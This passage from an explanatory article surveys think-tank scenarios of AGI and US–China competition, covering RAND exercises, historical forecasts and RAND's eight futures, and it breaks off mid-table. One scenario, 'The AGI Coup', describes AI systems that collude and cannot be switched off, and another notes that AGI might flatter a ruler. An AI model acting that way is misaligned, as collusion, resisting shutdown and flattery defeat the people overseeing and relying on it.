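# National-security think-tank scenarios of artificial general intelligence

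## What these scenarios are and who writes them

In national-security scenarios of artificial general intelligence (AGI), defense and security researchers work out how AGI, meaning AI that can do any intellectual task a human can, might emerge and what governments would do about it. Some scenarios are short narratives, and others are exercises in which players act as officials responding to an invented crisis. Most involve competition between the United States and China, and they are meant mainly for policymakers in Washington. The main producers are RAND, the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) and the Atlantic Council.

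In one RAND exercise, participants play members of the Principals Committee, the cabinet-level group of the US National Security Council that advises the president. A facilitator playing the national security adviser tells them that, according to intelligence agencies, the Chinese Communist Party has decided to spend $200 billion on a program meant to reach AGI within 12 months. The players must advise the president without knowing whether the timetable is realistic or what exactly China would gain by meeting it. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes six runs of this exercise, in which the players spent much of their discussion on those two uncertainties.

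### The organizations

RAND, a nonprofit based in Santa Monica, California, has the closest formal ties to government of the four. It runs four federally funded research and development centers, which are private bodies that do studies and analysis for a sponsoring department. The Department of Defense, now also called the Department of War, sponsors three of them, and the Department of Homeland Security sponsors one. The oldest of the three defense centers, Project AIR FORCE, dates to 1948, according to the Department of Defense's list, *Federally Funded Research and Development Centers*. Another works for the Army. RAND's *About NSRD* lists the Joint Staff, the Navy, the Marine Corps and the defense intelligence agencies among the sponsors of the third.

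The AGI work is done outside these centers. RAND launched it in December 2023 to address one question, which Mitre and Predd state in *On the Geopolitics of AGI*: how should the US government respond to the potential emergence of AGI? The work now has its own center, funded by gifts and RAND's own income. In *Center for the Geopolitics of AGI*, RAND reports that it has run hundreds of simulations there for policymakers, executives, academics and foreign partners. RAND's AGI scenarios are therefore not official planning documents. Its researchers chose the subject themselves, and no government department has to respond to what they write.

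CNAS is much younger. It says Kurt Campbell and Michèle Flournoy founded it in Washington in 2007 to "reclaim the pragmatic center in the national security debate". Flournoy was under secretary of defense for policy from 2009 to 2012, and Campbell was deputy secretary of state in 2024 and early 2025. Careers like these are probably CNAS's most important tie to government, though it has also taken government contracts. It calls itself bipartisan and says it keeps sole editorial control of what it publishes. *Artificial Intelligence Security and Stability* describes CNAS's main AI project, which aims to inform government decisions on matters ranging from the control of advanced chips to how Chinese officials think about AI and stability.

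CSIS began at Georgetown University in 1962 and later became independent. It is a large Washington institution that works on defense, diplomacy, trade and technology, and it addresses Congress and foreign embassies as much as the Pentagon. John Hamre became its head in 2000, directly after serving as deputy secretary of defense. Former secretaries of state Dean Acheson and Christian Herter helped found the Atlantic Council in 1961 to support the alliance between the United States and Europe, and allied governments remain part of its audience. Its strategy center is named after Brent Scowcroft, national security adviser to two presidents. Neither CSIS nor the Atlantic Council runs a federally funded research center, so their influence depends on who reads their work and who has worked there.

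### What counts as AGI

Frontier AI, a term used throughout this literature, means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. It refers to existing systems, and which ones it covers changes with each major release. AGI is harder to define. Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025) wrote in *Infinite Potential*, a companion to the report on the China exercise, that the world had not yet seen AGI and did not fully agree on what it was. They noted that some people define it by human-level performance on every intellectual task, and others by the ability to move rapidly beyond human level. Other definitions are economic. METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, lists proposals that tie AGI to $100 billion in profits or to 10 percent annual growth in the world economy.

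Two RAND studies define AGI differently. *How Artificial General Intelligence Could Affect the Rise and Fall of Nations* (Pavel, Ke and colleagues, 2025) defines it as powerful AI "capable of performing any intellectual task that humans can perform". *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) starts from a similar idea, AI that can substitute for human thinking on most or all economic and military tasks. For its analysis, however, it defines AGI as a discontinuous change from existing AI, one that brings its owner materially different payoffs.

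Suppose a system equals people at every intellectual task, but companies and armies adopt it slowly and rivals copy it within months. It would count as AGI under the definition that Pavel and colleagues use, but it may not under the one in Abraham and colleagues' model, because no payoff has jumped. Pavel and colleagues can therefore leave open who gains from AGI, and their scenarios explore different outcomes. The United States comes out stronger in some, China in others, and neither in others still. Abraham and colleagues include the jump in payoff in their definition, so the question left open is whether two governments that both see a prize will rush for it.

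CNAS's *Superpowers and AGI* (2026) defines AGI by capability, as human-level performance on a wide variety of tasks, and argues that building it would not automatically bring geopolitical dominance. A state would still have to find valuable uses for AGI that cost less than the alternatives, and it might sometimes fail. This argument would be awkward to make if the definition of AGI already included large payoffs.

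Players in the China exercise had the same difficulty. Predd and colleagues found that players' advice depended on how much time they thought they had to act, which in turn depended on how they defined AGI. Players who thought AGI would give a first-mover advantage, meaning a lasting gain in power for the first state to reach it, wanted a more aggressive response, even if it meant bypassing the government's usual procedures.

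A more radical doubt is whether there will be any single moment to respond to. In January 2026 the Federation of American Scientists (2026) brought together two members of Congress, Bill Foster and Ted Lieu, with experts from RAND, the Carnegie Endowment and elsewhere. Participants broadly agreed that the risks do not depend on one technological milestone and grow as AI systems become more capable, general and autonomous. The CNAS report divides the future into phases according to which country has AGI, but warns that the phases might blur together if the arrival of AGI is neither sudden nor observable. An exercise needs a dated crisis for its players to respond to, so policy advice drawn from one is safer if it would also hold if AGI arrived gradually.

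### Forecasts, scenarios, exercises and models

Four kinds of work bear on the contest over AGI, and readers often take one for another.

A forecast attaches a probability to an outcome, usually by a date. Pavel and colleagues quote a survey of AI researchers, published in January 2024, that put the chance of machines being able to do all human tasks by 2047 at 50 percent. This concerns only when AGI might come, and a forecast of the race itself would have to add a probability that China gets there first. Forecasters can be held to account by comparing their stated probabilities with what happened over many questions.

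A scenario is a possible course of events with no probability attached. In "Cold War 2", one of the futures that Pavel and colleagues describe, the United States and China each try and fail to keep research and resources from the other. The two end up with roughly equivalent AGI and an uneasy balance in which the United States has lost its clear military and economic edge. Pavel and colleagues say that their scenarios are not predictions, and they chose futures for the size of the consequences rather than for likelihood. Readers can judge such a scenario by whether each step could follow from the one before and whether its assumptions are explicit. After each narrative, Pavel and colleagues discuss what it depends on. After describing a future in which American leadership in AI pays off, for example, they concede that a lead may be worth little if a fast follower can get most of the benefit.

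In a tabletop exercise, the researchers write the crisis and the players decide how to respond. RAND's AGI exercises last two hours and need no preparation, so the staff can repeat the same crisis with different groups of 10 to 16 people. Smith and colleagues look in the notes for the judgments the players were trying to make, the capabilities they wished the government had, and the plans they wished had already been written. The notes are evidence of how people, many of them experienced in government or the technology industry, respond under some time pressure. The Chinese program in the opening example is invented, and running the exercise six times doesn't show how likely such a program is. But the runs can show that experienced people disagree about what the same briefing means.

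In a formal model, payoffs determine the decision. Abraham and colleagues imagine two countries that simultaneously choose either a baseline pace or an accelerated one that gives less attention to risk, neither knowing the other's choice. Exactly one of them will develop AGI and receive a payoff A, while the other will adopt the technology later and receive a payoff B. Each country's probability of being first, p, depends on both choices. Leaving risk aside, its expected payoff is pA + (1 − p)B, so raising p adds the increase in p multiplied by the gap between A and B. With invented values of 10 for A and 4 for B, raising p from 50 to 70 percent adds 0.2 × 6, or 1.2. A country that expects the added danger of a hurried AGI to reduce its payoff by more than 1.2 has no reason to accelerate.

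The trouble arises because each government weighs only its own choice. Abraham and colleagues show how two countries can get stuck in a position that neither can leave alone without losing out, although both would gain by leaving it together. When the advantage of being first outweighs the perceived risks of haste, both tend to accelerate. If they see the risks as greater, they may still accelerate, but an agreement to slow down becomes more stable. In a later RAND paper, *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, Root (2026) models the same contest as a series of interactions between the United States and China.

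Comparing these works makes their assumptions easier to see. Abraham and colleagues assume that exactly one country develops AGI, which rules out "Cold War 2". They also give both countries the same information and the same view of the risks, whereas the players in the China exercise could not agree on the risks among themselves. Both simplifications are acceptable in a model meant to isolate incentives. But if a model and a scenario both show the United States and China racing, readers should be cautious about counting them as two independent findings, because the race may be an assumption in both.

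### Why security planners work this way

Security officials often have to make decisions about events with few precedents before the evidence is in. Nobody can estimate the effect of AGI on the military balance from past cases, because there are none. Waiting for the first case is also risky, because chip export rules, security at AI companies and communication channels with Beijing all take time to arrange. Mitre and Predd accept AI that matches or exceeds human abilities as a "technically credible possibility" and argue that assuming otherwise would leave the United States with no ideas ready if such AI arrived.

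Pavel and colleagues cite the economist Thomas Schelling, who warned in a 1962 foreword to a book on Pearl Harbor that planners tend to "confuse the unfamiliar with the improbable". They argue that unlikely futures are worth studying because even a small chance of an enormous loss can justify preparation. RAND's *America Should Assume the Worst About AI* makes a similar case from recent experience. The Biden administration wanted "stable and predictable" relations with Moscow so that it could concentrate on China, but Russia then invaded Ukraine. The paper argues that policymakers could see many of the forces behind such shocks but mostly had not planned for the hardest forms those forces might take.

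The way governments make policy is a further reason to use scenarios for AGI. Smith and colleagues think Washington is unlikely to deal with AGI mainly through rules adopted in advance. They expect policy to develop through crises and particular incidents. If they are right, rehearsing a crisis is a fairly direct way to prepare. Girven, who writes about the exercises for RAND, describes their goal as "not prediction but preparedness".

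One weakness of the argument from small chances and large losses is that it applies to every catastrophe a capable writer can make plausible, while officials have limited time and money. Officials can learn from a scenario without a probability that no plan exists for a certain kind of emergency, but not whether to fund that plan ahead of one for a pandemic or a war over Taiwan. Pavel and colleagues also acknowledge that, because they interviewed mainly AI experts, their scenarios may give technical factors too much weight and repeat any blind spots the experts shared.

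Scenario writing began with planning for nuclear war. SRI's *Scenario planning* notes that its origins are "widely ascribed" to Herman Kahn, a strategist at RAND in the early Cold War, and Fosbrook (2017), in *How Scenarios Became Corporate Strategies*, traces it from American thermonuclear defense projects to company planning at the end of the 1960s. Kahn became publicly known with *On Thermonuclear War* (1960), which argued that such a war was possible and survivable. The book treated nuclear strategy as an application of game theory, according to INFORMS's *Herman Kahn at RAND*, so Kahn was comfortable with formal models as well as scenarios. He left RAND and in 1961 founded the Hudson Institute, where he came to complain that calculation had crowded judgment out of planning. He saw scenarios as a way to train the imagination. Firms such as Shell adopted the method because their forecasts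 could only extend existing trends. Kahn's detractors saw him as a cynical cold warrior, as FARSIGHT's *The Eccentric World of Herman Kahn* recalls, and he became one of the models for Dr. Strangelove.

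## Security studies of AI before 2022 and how they fared

In 1964, three years after Kahn left, RAND published a study in which experts predicted when machine intelligence would arrive. Defense and intelligence bodies returned to the subject several times in later decades, and many of their claims are now old enough to check against what happened. By late 2026, companies were selling general-purpose models that write software, interpret images and carry out long tasks with little supervision, but there was no agreement that any of them was AGI.

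### Delphi and the machine with a high IQ

Gordon and Helmer (1964), in *Report on a Long-Range Forecasting Study*, wanted to forecast up to 50 years ahead but found almost no tested way to do it. They used Delphi, in which experts answer repeated questionnaires without meeting. The method originated at RAND in the late 1940s, according to a later critical review published by RAND. According to the guide *Delphi* (2016), its two essential features are that participants don't know who else is taking part and that the organizers share the group's answers and reasons with them before asking again. The aim is to keep eloquent or eminent people from swaying the rest.

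Gordon and Helmer approached about 150 people. Of the 82 who replied, 42 were RAND staff or consultants. Six panels, on scientific breakthroughs, population, automation, space, war prevention and weapons, each answered four questionnaires about two months apart. In the first round the science panel listed inventions that were urgently needed and feasible within 50 years. The organizers reduced the answers to 49 items, including computing machines becoming the most significant source of intelligence on earth.

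In the second round, each expert estimated the probability that the event would occur in each of a series of periods, and the organizers calculated the year by which that expert gave it a 50 percent chance. They then took the median and quartiles of those years. In the third round, the experts learned where they agreed, and dissenters gave their reasons. In the fourth, they saw the majority view and the minority's reasons and could revise their dates.

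Estimates could change a lot under this treatment. The median date for widespread use of personality-changing drugs went from 2050 to 2000 and then to 1983, while the span of the middle half of the estimates shrank from 66 years to 20. Gordon and Helmer had made the question's wording sharper along the way. They could only conjecture that this had narrowed the range, and they were even less sure why the median had moved.

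In the most relevant item, the automation panel forecast when a machine would comprehend standard IQ tests and score above 150. "Comprehend" meant only that the machine could answer questions printed in English, possibly with diagrams. The panel's final median was 1990. No machine could do anything like this in 1990, and models that read such questions and answer them well arrived only in the 2020s, more than 30 years later than forecast.

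The rounds of feedback seem to have made the forecast worse. In the third round the median was 1995 and the quartiles were 1985 and 2025, so a quarter of the panel expected to wait until at least 2025. By the last round the upper quartile had dropped to 2000. Some of this drop may come from turnover among the respondents, or from a late addition to the question clarifying that the machine only had to give answers. But the most cautious quarter had been nearly right, and their view was left out of the published consensus.

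The automation panel also agreed more closely than usual. Across the study, Gordon and Helmer found that the middle half of estimates spanned about as many years as remained until the median date, which fell a third of the way through that span. For an event 26 years away, that would give a range of about 1981 to 2007, but the automation panel's range was only 1984 to 2000.

Other forecasts from the same study help to show what kind of question the method could handle.

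| Event | Median year (quartiles) | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Global satellite communications | 1968 (1967–1970) | Right |
| Widespread automatic decision-making in industrial and national planning | 1979 (1977–1997) | Too vague to score |
| Controlled thermonuclear power | 1986 (1980–2000) | Early: no fusion plant supplies a grid |
| Machine scoring above 150 on IQ tests | 1990 (1984–2000) | Early by more than 30 years |
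| General immunization against bacterial and viral diseases | 1994 (1983–2000) | Early: none exists |

The panels did well where engineers were already working to a timetable, as with satellites. They did worse on thermonuclear power and the IQ machine, which each needed a discovery that nobody had yet made. Gordon and Helmer acknowledged that such a study could not hope to uncover unexpected breakthroughs and had to concentrate on what people could extrapolate from the present.

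One panelist objected that publishing a forecast might change the outcome. The objection applies equally to later scenarios of a race with China, and Gordon and Helmer answered it mathematically. Let f(x) be the probability of an event once the public has heard it put at x. If the announcement makes people work to prevent the event, f falls as x rises. Suppose, with invented numbers, that f(x) = 0.6 − 0.5x. Publishing a forecast of 60 percent would make the probability 30 percent, but publishing a forecast of 40 percent would make it 40 percent, so that forecast would be accurate. An honest expert can therefore, in principle, give a forecast that remains correct after publication. Gordon and Helmer granted that experts might still be tempted to adjust their answers to influence events.

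### JASON's advice to the Pentagon

By January 2017 neural networks had overtaken people at some kinds of image recognition and at Go. The Pentagon asked JASON, a group of scientists that advises the US government, to explain these advances and how they might relate to AGI. JASON's *Perspectives on Research in Artificial Intelligence and Artificial General Intelligence* (2017) was based on unclassified briefings, mostly from academics. It was a technical review with no survey or scenarios.

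JASON saw "no present signs of any corresponding revolution in AGI" and recommended that the Pentagon keep its spending on AGI research modest. Its assessment was fair for the small field that called itself AGI research. But JASON wrongly expected that the technologies behind the AI boom of the time might affect AGI "only modestly". The general-purpose models of 2026 are deep neural networks, the technology that JASON's report explained at length, trained on a far larger scale.

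JASON was mistaken partly because it treated AGI as a minor branch of AI, with few researchers and little funding, and so did not count progress elsewhere in AI as progress toward AGI. It also believed that deep networks needed large sets of human-labeled examples and that substitutes existed only in special cases. Language models mostly avoided this need by learning to predict the next word in ordinary text, which requires no labels.

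Recent history also seemed to support JASON's caution. A 1997 newspaper article had suggested that when a computer beat a human Go champion, it would be a sign that artificial intelligence was becoming "as good as the real thing". A computer beat one in 2016, using neural networks and massive search, but JASON saw no breakthrough in general machine thinking. It was reasonable to suspect that specialized programs would pass other supposed tests of general intelligence too.

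But JASON came close to predicting what happened. Its report includes a street photograph in which software could outline the people and recognize that one of them was playing an accordion. No machine of the time could discuss whether a passer-by would put money in the player's tip bag. JASON thought it "by no means impossible" that deep learning could do this, given a data set covering enough of human activity. That judgment was right, but it is hard to reconcile with JASON's advice to treat AGI as a side issue.

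JASON judged in its technical chapters that policy was holding back the spread of self-driving vehicles more than technology was. In its more cautious chapter on defense, it wrote that their performance was only just becoming acceptable in easy conditions, and that autonomous ground vehicles for the military would take at least a decade of hard work. The first judgment was premature, since driverless taxis needed years more engineering before they served more than a few places. The caution in the defense chapter has held up much better, though the decade does not end until January 2027.

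Two of JASON's other findings remain true of frontier AI. JASON found that cutting-edge AI research was increasingly possible only for large organizations with big data sets and large banks of graphics processors. It also warned that neural networks were weak on reliability and verification, because they fail in ways that people have little intuition for.

### Congress, the intelligence agencies and CNAS

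The Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and National Security* (April 2018) told members of Congress that experts generally agreed general AI, meaning human-level intelligence across a broad range of tasks, was "many decades" away. Nobody can yet confirm whether this forecast was right, but it was probably too long, because Pavel and colleagues quote an even chance of general AI by 2047, only 29 years after the report, and many forecasters now expect it sooner. The forecast was also poor guidance for planning, because AI that falls short of this definition has raised security problems well within a decade.

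The same report's spending figures have held up better. The Congressional Research Service estimated that US technology companies invested $20 billion to $30 billion in AI in 2016, roughly 33 to 50 times the Pentagon's unclassified AI spending of just over $600 million that fiscal year. The report also cited estimates that company investment might grow to as much as $126 billion by 2025, which proved too low.

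A year earlier, Gregory Allen and Taniel Chan had taken a different approach in *Artificial Intelligence and National Security*, a 132-page Belfer Center study for the research arm of the US intelligence agencies. They compared AI with nuclear weapons, aerospace, cyber and biotechnology, four earlier technologies that had changed warfare. From these cases they drew three policy goals: preserving American technological leadership, supporting peaceful and commercial use, and reducing the risk of catastrophe. Past cases give a firmer basis for planning than a panel's guess, but AI may not behave like any of the earlier technologies.

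The Washington Times (2017) quoted Allen and Chan's forecast that AI would "dramatically augment autonomous weapons and espionage capabilities" and be a key aspect of military power. The newspaper listed swarms of small exploding drones among the coming weapons. The mass use of small attack drones in Ukraine has shown that this was right in direction, although people still steer many of them. The wording of the broader forecast, such as "dramatically" and "key aspect", gives no threshold at which it would fail. Allen and Chan also called it a speculative but plausible hypothesis that general AI could threaten humanity's existence. That is too vague to score, but it put general AI on the security agenda when JASON was advising the Pentagon to give it little weight.

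Their study also recommended that the Pentagon conduct war games about AI, as reported in Nextgov's *Now Is the Time to Think About How Artificial Intelligence Will Change War* (2017). RAND's later AGI exercises are broader and concern the whole government.

In June 2018 the Center for a New American Security (2018) made a broader comparison than Allen and Chan had. It suggested that AI might bring changes like those of industrialization, altering jobs, the balance between labor and capital, and national politics. It cited an estimate by the McKinsey Global Institute that existing technology could automate about 45 percent of job tasks in the US economy. That estimate cannot be tested against outcomes in 2026, because it concerned what was technically possible and gave no date by which employers would automate those tasks.

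### The intelligence community's survey of 2022

In November 2022, a few weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT, Kilian, Ventura and Bailey published *Examining The Differential Risk from High-Level Artificial Intelligence*, a study much closer in form to the later scenario sets. All three were connected with the National Intelligence University, which is part of the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, and Mark Bailey listed an address at the university, but they stressed that the views were their own. The study broke the future of AI into 14 dimensions, such as the speed of the transition, who controls the technology and how states compete, each with three or four possible conditions. The transition, for example, could be slow, moderate, competitive or fast.

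Kilian and colleagues used ten dimensions with three possible conditions each and four dimensions with four each, which gives 3¹⁰ × 4⁴, or 15,116,544, possible futures. (They count 47 conditions in all, but this calculation uses 46.) That is too many scenarios to write out, so they worked with pairs of conditions. They surveyed people at universities and AI companies, including DeepMind and OpenAI, along with risk analysts in defense and intelligence, and recruited others through forums and conferences on AI risk. Respondents scored each condition for impact or likelihood. The team received 79 surveys on likelihood but only 42 on impact, which many experts found harder to judge.

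The researchers gave each pair the average of its two members' scores for impact and for likelihood. For example, AGI scored 0.74 for impact and 0.51 for likelihood, and a competitive transition scored 0.50 and 0.55, so the pair scored 0.62 and 0.53. They then removed duplicate and inconsistent pairs, and an algorithm sorted the remaining 1,120 into four groups of pairs with similar scores. Each group became the basis for a scenario.

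Averaging is a weak way to judge whether two things will happen together. If two independent events each have a 50 percent chance, the chance of both is 25 percent, but the average of their chances is 50 percent. Sorting by score also tends to group conditions that are equally alarming or equally likely, whether or not one would lead to the other.

Respondents gave their highest likelihood score, 78, to advanced AI emerging in the United States or Europe, which looks right so far. They gave 66 to its arrival in 20 to 40 years, 43 to more than 40 years and 42 to less than 20. These are separate ratings that add up to 151, so they are not probabilities, although Kilian and colleagues sometimes write them with a percent sign. Respondents found arrival before 2042 no more likely than arrival after 2062. Their timeline now seems late, but it is too early to judge. The study also quotes one researcher,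 Connor Leahy, who put the chance of AGI by 2030 at 50 percent.

Respondents also thought a new or hybrid technical approach was more likely to produce advanced AI than the one in use at the time. The leading models of 2026 are still large neural networks, but they also use reinforcement learning and outside software tools. Readers may disagree about whether that makes them "hybrid", so the respondents' judgment is too vague to score.

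The four scenarios suffer more from the method. In "Balancing Act", countries turn inward and advanced AI arrives after 2062. In "Accelerating Change", technology companies overtake states as the dominant powers and advanced AI arrives between 2042 and 2062. "Shadow Intelligent Networks" has the same dates, but general ability emerges from many connected systems rather than one. Only "Emergence" has advanced AI arriving before 2042. It begins in a non-Western state during an arms race, as computing power already in place allows a sudden jump in ability.

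None of the four scenarios combines an early arrival with American companies in the lead. Policymakers faced something close to that combination by late 2026, and respondents had rated a Western origin as the most likely condition of all. The early date and the non-Western origin probably ended up in the same scenario because both had scored high for impact. Officials who read only the four narratives would have associated early AI with Asia.

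### What the errors have in common

Few of these studies treated AI as only a set of narrow military tools, so that view does not explain most of their errors. JASON's chapter on defense did take this view, and deals with recognizing targets and driving trucks. But Gordon and Helmer's automation panel worried about mass unemployment as early as 1964, and Gordon and Helmer themselves imagined an economy that needed only the ablest people to manage it. Allen and Chan wrote about a threat to human existence, and CNAS about a change on the scale of industrialization.

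A better explanation, at least for JASON and the Congressional Research Service, is that they placed general AI beyond the period for which anyone had to plan. Gordon and Helmer's panel made the opposite mistake and expected a highly intelligent machine a generation too soon. Kilian and colleagues' respondents fall between the two, since most thought general AI likely within the careers of younger officials. The record therefore doesn't support a simple rule such as "security analysts always expect AI too late".

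The older official advice looks most dated on the role of private companies. JASON found that only large organizations could do the leading research, and the Congressional Research Service had figures showing where the money was being spent. JASON nevertheless advised the Pentagon to become a "smart buyer", supporting basic research and employing program officers who understood the field. A buyer has little say over what a company develops for its other customers, or when. "Accelerating Change", by Kilian and colleagues, is the clear exception because it treats companies as powers in their own right. The criticism applies only partly to Allen and Chan, since supporting commercial use was one of their main goals.

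The studies also estimate the timing of gradual developments as if they were single events, a habit that none of these explanations covers. Gordon and Helmer admitted that they had sometimes asked for a specific date for developments that were bound to be gradual. The Congressional Research Service's "many decades" and the time bands in the 2022 survey have the same flaw.

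## RAND's eight geopolitical futures

RAND's best-known set of AGI scenarios has no dates. In a study RAND published in July 2025 (RR-A3034-2), Pavel and colleagues assume that AGI is possible and will transform the world, and they ask which countries would gain or lose power as a result.

*AI and Geopolitics* (Pavel, Ke and colleagues, 2023), an earlier paper that shares four authors with this one, addressed a simpler version of the question. It sorted the near future into four scenarios by who controlled AI: American companies carried on with little regulation, the US government took over AI development, three Chinese organizations announced a surprise breakthrough, or governments and companies around the world formed a consortium. The experts consulted thought China was highly unlikely to produce a major new advance, because the United States was better at supporting private innovation.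 But China might do better at building existing AI into its workplaces and weapons.

The two studies differ on how far governments can control AI. In 2023 Pavel and colleagues wrote that AI had no obvious inputs to regulate, since data and computing power were widely available. By 2025 they treated export controls on advanced chips as a way for Washington to influence how many developers could build AGI. Several of the 2025 futures depend on whether these controls work.

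For the 2025 study, Pavel and colleagues first read academic work on AI and geopolitics. They found little theory, so they also drew on statements by companies, technologists and independent journalists. They drafted a set of scenarios and then interviewed 26 AI researchers and geopolitical thinkers, some of them former policymakers, for about an hour each. After the interviews and some further reading, they revised the drafts into the final eight scenarios.

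### Assumption-based planning

Pavel and colleagues drew on a RAND method for finding out what a plan takes for granted. Dewar, Builder and colleagues (1993), in *Assumption-Based Planning*, describe how they developed it to help the US Army think about its doctrine up to 30 years ahead. They define an assumption as an assertion about the future that underlies an organization's current plans or operations. The method has five steps:

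1. Find the important assumptions, meaning those whose failure would force significant changes to the plan.
2. Find which of these are vulnerable, meaning that a plausible event within the planning period would break them.
3. Define signposts, which are events or thresholds that clearly show an assumption becoming more or less vulnerable.
4. Define shaping actions, which try to stop an assumption from failing, or to make it fail if the planners would prefer that.
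5. Define hedging actions, which prepare the organization in case the assumption fails anyway.

Shaping actions and hedging actions are easy to confuse. Dewar's later book, also called *Assumption-Based Planning* (2002), gives the example of someone who plans to drive to a restaurant in an unreliable car. Having the car repaired is a shaping action, and arranging to borrow a neighbor's car is a hedging action.

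Dewar and colleagues also describe a business case in which Shell was considering a multibillion-dollar platform to extract gas from the Troll field. Its plan assumed that European countries would keep their 35 percent limit on Soviet gas. Shell's planners imagined a reforming Soviet Union that would compete for the European market and push prices down. They looked for politicians who might lead such a change and identified Mikhail Gorbachev as one of them. To hedge, Shell worked to cut the platform's cost and avoided buying other oil companies at high prices. When oil prices fell, it could buy reserves at half their price six months earlier.

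Pavel and colleagues carry out only the early part of this method. They identify assumptions at length, though these belong to imagined futures rather than an existing plan. They complete part of the second step by pointing out some assumptions that could easily fail. They say they used the method to look for signposts, but they mostly describe broad conditions, such as continued cooperation among allies, and give no threshold an official could use to judge when one had failed. They decline to make specific recommendations from the assumptions, but their conclusion names three general priorities: American leadership in research and talent, alliances built on shared principles for governing AGI, and strong safety protocols.

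Dewar and colleagues allow planners to stop early if they only want to get people thinking differently about uncertainty, which is close to RAND's aim here. The lack of a plan is a bigger problem. When Dewar and colleagues tried the method on an Army wish list that ignored cost, they found only very general assumptions, because nobody had yet made the difficult choices. RAND's eight futures have a similar weakness. Officials can learn from them what AGI might do to American power, but not which current policy would fail first.

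### The eight futures

For the final set, Pavel and colleagues wrote eight futures, one for each combination of answers to two questions. The first is whether one actor leads the development of AGI or several race closely. The second is who gains power as a result, and it has four possible answers, one of which is that development halts.

| | United States gains | US adversaries gain | Both lose power | Development halts |
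|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Several actors race** | Multilateral Coalition of Democracies Leads | Cold War 2 | The Wild Frontier | The Corked Bottle |
| **One actor leads** | The New '90s | Authoritarian Advantage | The AGI Coup | Mushroom Cloud Computing |

In "Multilateral Coalition of Democracies Leads", developers in the United States, Europe, China and Japan all build AGI, but the United States and its allies put it to use faster and restrict their rivals' access to chips and data. This future depends on the allies continuing to cooperate, because the United States does not control the chip supply chain and could not enforce the restrictions alone.

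In "Cold War 2", the United States and China end up with equivalent AGI. This counts as a gain for America's adversaries because the United States loses its previous edge. The scenario depends on AGI remaining so expensive that only large companies and states can afford it. Both countries deploy autonomous aircraft, ships and submarines around existing disputes such as Taiwan, which makes an accidental war more likely.

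If AGI were cheap and easy to copy, the result would be closer to "The Wild Frontier". In this scenario, developers release powerful models openly or lose them to theft, and companies, criminals and political radicals run AGI for their own purposes. Governments lose power because they must deal with many disruptions at once. Pavel and colleagues compare this with the fear in the 1960s, after China's first nuclear test, that many more states would soon have the bomb. Only a handful more ever got it, so the comparison is less alarming than it looks.

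In "The Corked Bottle", an AI malfunction damages critical infrastructure and frightens governments into a treaty that limits AGI development and lets international monitors into their data centers. The United States and China sign it but continue the work in secret. The treaty can have an effect only if the accident happens early enough and AGI remains too hard for smaller groups to build.

In "Authoritarian Advantage," China gains mainly by using AGI well. It exports surveillance systems and replaces low-skilled workers with robots, while unemployment and disinformation weaken the United States. The scenario's main assumption is that AGI would fix old weaknesses of authoritarian rule, such as officials telling a dictator only what he wants to hear. Pavel and colleagues note that many people in the West once wrongly feared Soviet planning would outperform markets, and they cite a 1967 book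 by Herman Kahn as an example. Their argument that this time could be different requires AGI that is both loyal and truthful. But a system trained to please a ruler might flatter him as his officials do, and elsewhere the paper treats the reliable control of AGI as an open problem.

"The AGI Coup" begins with a few companies racing to build AGI and using it to speed up their own research. The companies' safeguards fail, and the systems coordinate with one another and become so essential that nobody can switch them off. Pavel and colleagues cite early research suggesting that language models could collude, but they assume collusion on a much larger scale than that research had shown. They don't try to explain how the takeover would happen, so this future is more useful as a warning than as a guide to where officials could intervene.

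In "Mushroom Cloud Computing", China comes to see the growing American lead and the restrictions on chips as a threat to its government's survival. It might respond by threatening or using force against Taiwan, where many of the world's advanced chips are made. Its response depends on whether Chinese leaders believe, rightly or wrongly, that AGI will permanently settle the balance of power. Pavel and colleagues compare China's position with Japan's before Pearl Harbor. They acknowledge that China, unlike Japan in 1941, has nuclear weapons and depends heavily on world trade, both of which might restrain it.

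### The New '90s, step by step

"The New '90s" is named for the decade after the Cold War, when no country matched the United States. It is the best of the eight futures for American power, but it depends on many things going right.

This future starts with models becoming much better at finding security flaws in software than at fixing them, which makes it dangerous to let everyone use them. The US government therefore takes direct control of AI development, although companies still build the systems in close partnership with it. In the coalition future, by contrast, defense keeps pace with attack, so the government can let companies and allies use AGI widely.

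The United States also has to get far ahead. It produces advanced chips on a large scale, builds big data centers and comes to depend much less on other countries. Foreign developers fall more than a year behind in creating AGI and several years behind in applying it. Pavel and colleagues suggest this could happen because export controls keep China from getting enough computing power, strict security prevents the theft of American models, or foreign developers fail to find a technique that needs fewer chips.

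Finally, developers have to solve alignment, the problem of making AI systems reliably pursue the goals people intend, and society has to adjust to AGI without the government losing its legitimacy. If all this happens, AGI speeds up research in materials, biology and manufacturing. The economy and the military grow stronger, and Washington decides who else may have the technology.

Changing one condition at a time leads toward other futures in the set. If defense caught up with attack, the government would lose its main reason for taking control, and the coalition future would become more likely. If China closed the gap, the result would be something like "Cold War 2". If thieves copied the models and sold them widely, the world would move toward "The Wild Frontier", and if alignment failed, toward "The AGI Coup".

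This combination is demanding because it requires four conditions: AI that favors attack, direct government control, a lead of more than a year and solved alignment. If each had a 70 percent chance, a figure invented for illustration, and they were independent, the chance of all four would be 0.7⁴, or about 24 percent. But the conditions affect one another. AI that favors attack makes government control more likely, which raises the combined chance. It also makes it easier to break into laboratories and steal their models, which threatens the lead.

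A more serious difficulty is what China would do while it was falling behind. "The New '90s" depends on a growing American lead and effective chip controls, but the same conditions drive China toward war in "Mushroom Cloud Computing". Pavel and colleagues deal with this by assuming that rivals in "The New '90s" are too weak to challenge the United States. That may be true once the lead is established, but it does not cover the period before. In 2023 Pavel and colleagues expected that an American government takeover of AI could start an arms race, as other governments launched their own programs. "The New '90s" includes a similar takeover but no such race.

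The unused steps of assumption-based planning would help here. For the assumption that rivals stay more than a year behind, one signpost might be that Chinese developers match two American models in a row within 12 months of their release. Better security at American laboratories would be a shaping action. Repairing the software that runs power grids would be a hedge, because it would limit the damage if a rival acquired the same tools for attack.

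### What the interviewees saw and said

The 26 interviewees never saw the eight futures. The interviewers showed them five earlier sketches, which concerned whether people would succeed in governing AGI.

| Sketch shown to interviewees | What happens | Closest final future |
|---|---|---|
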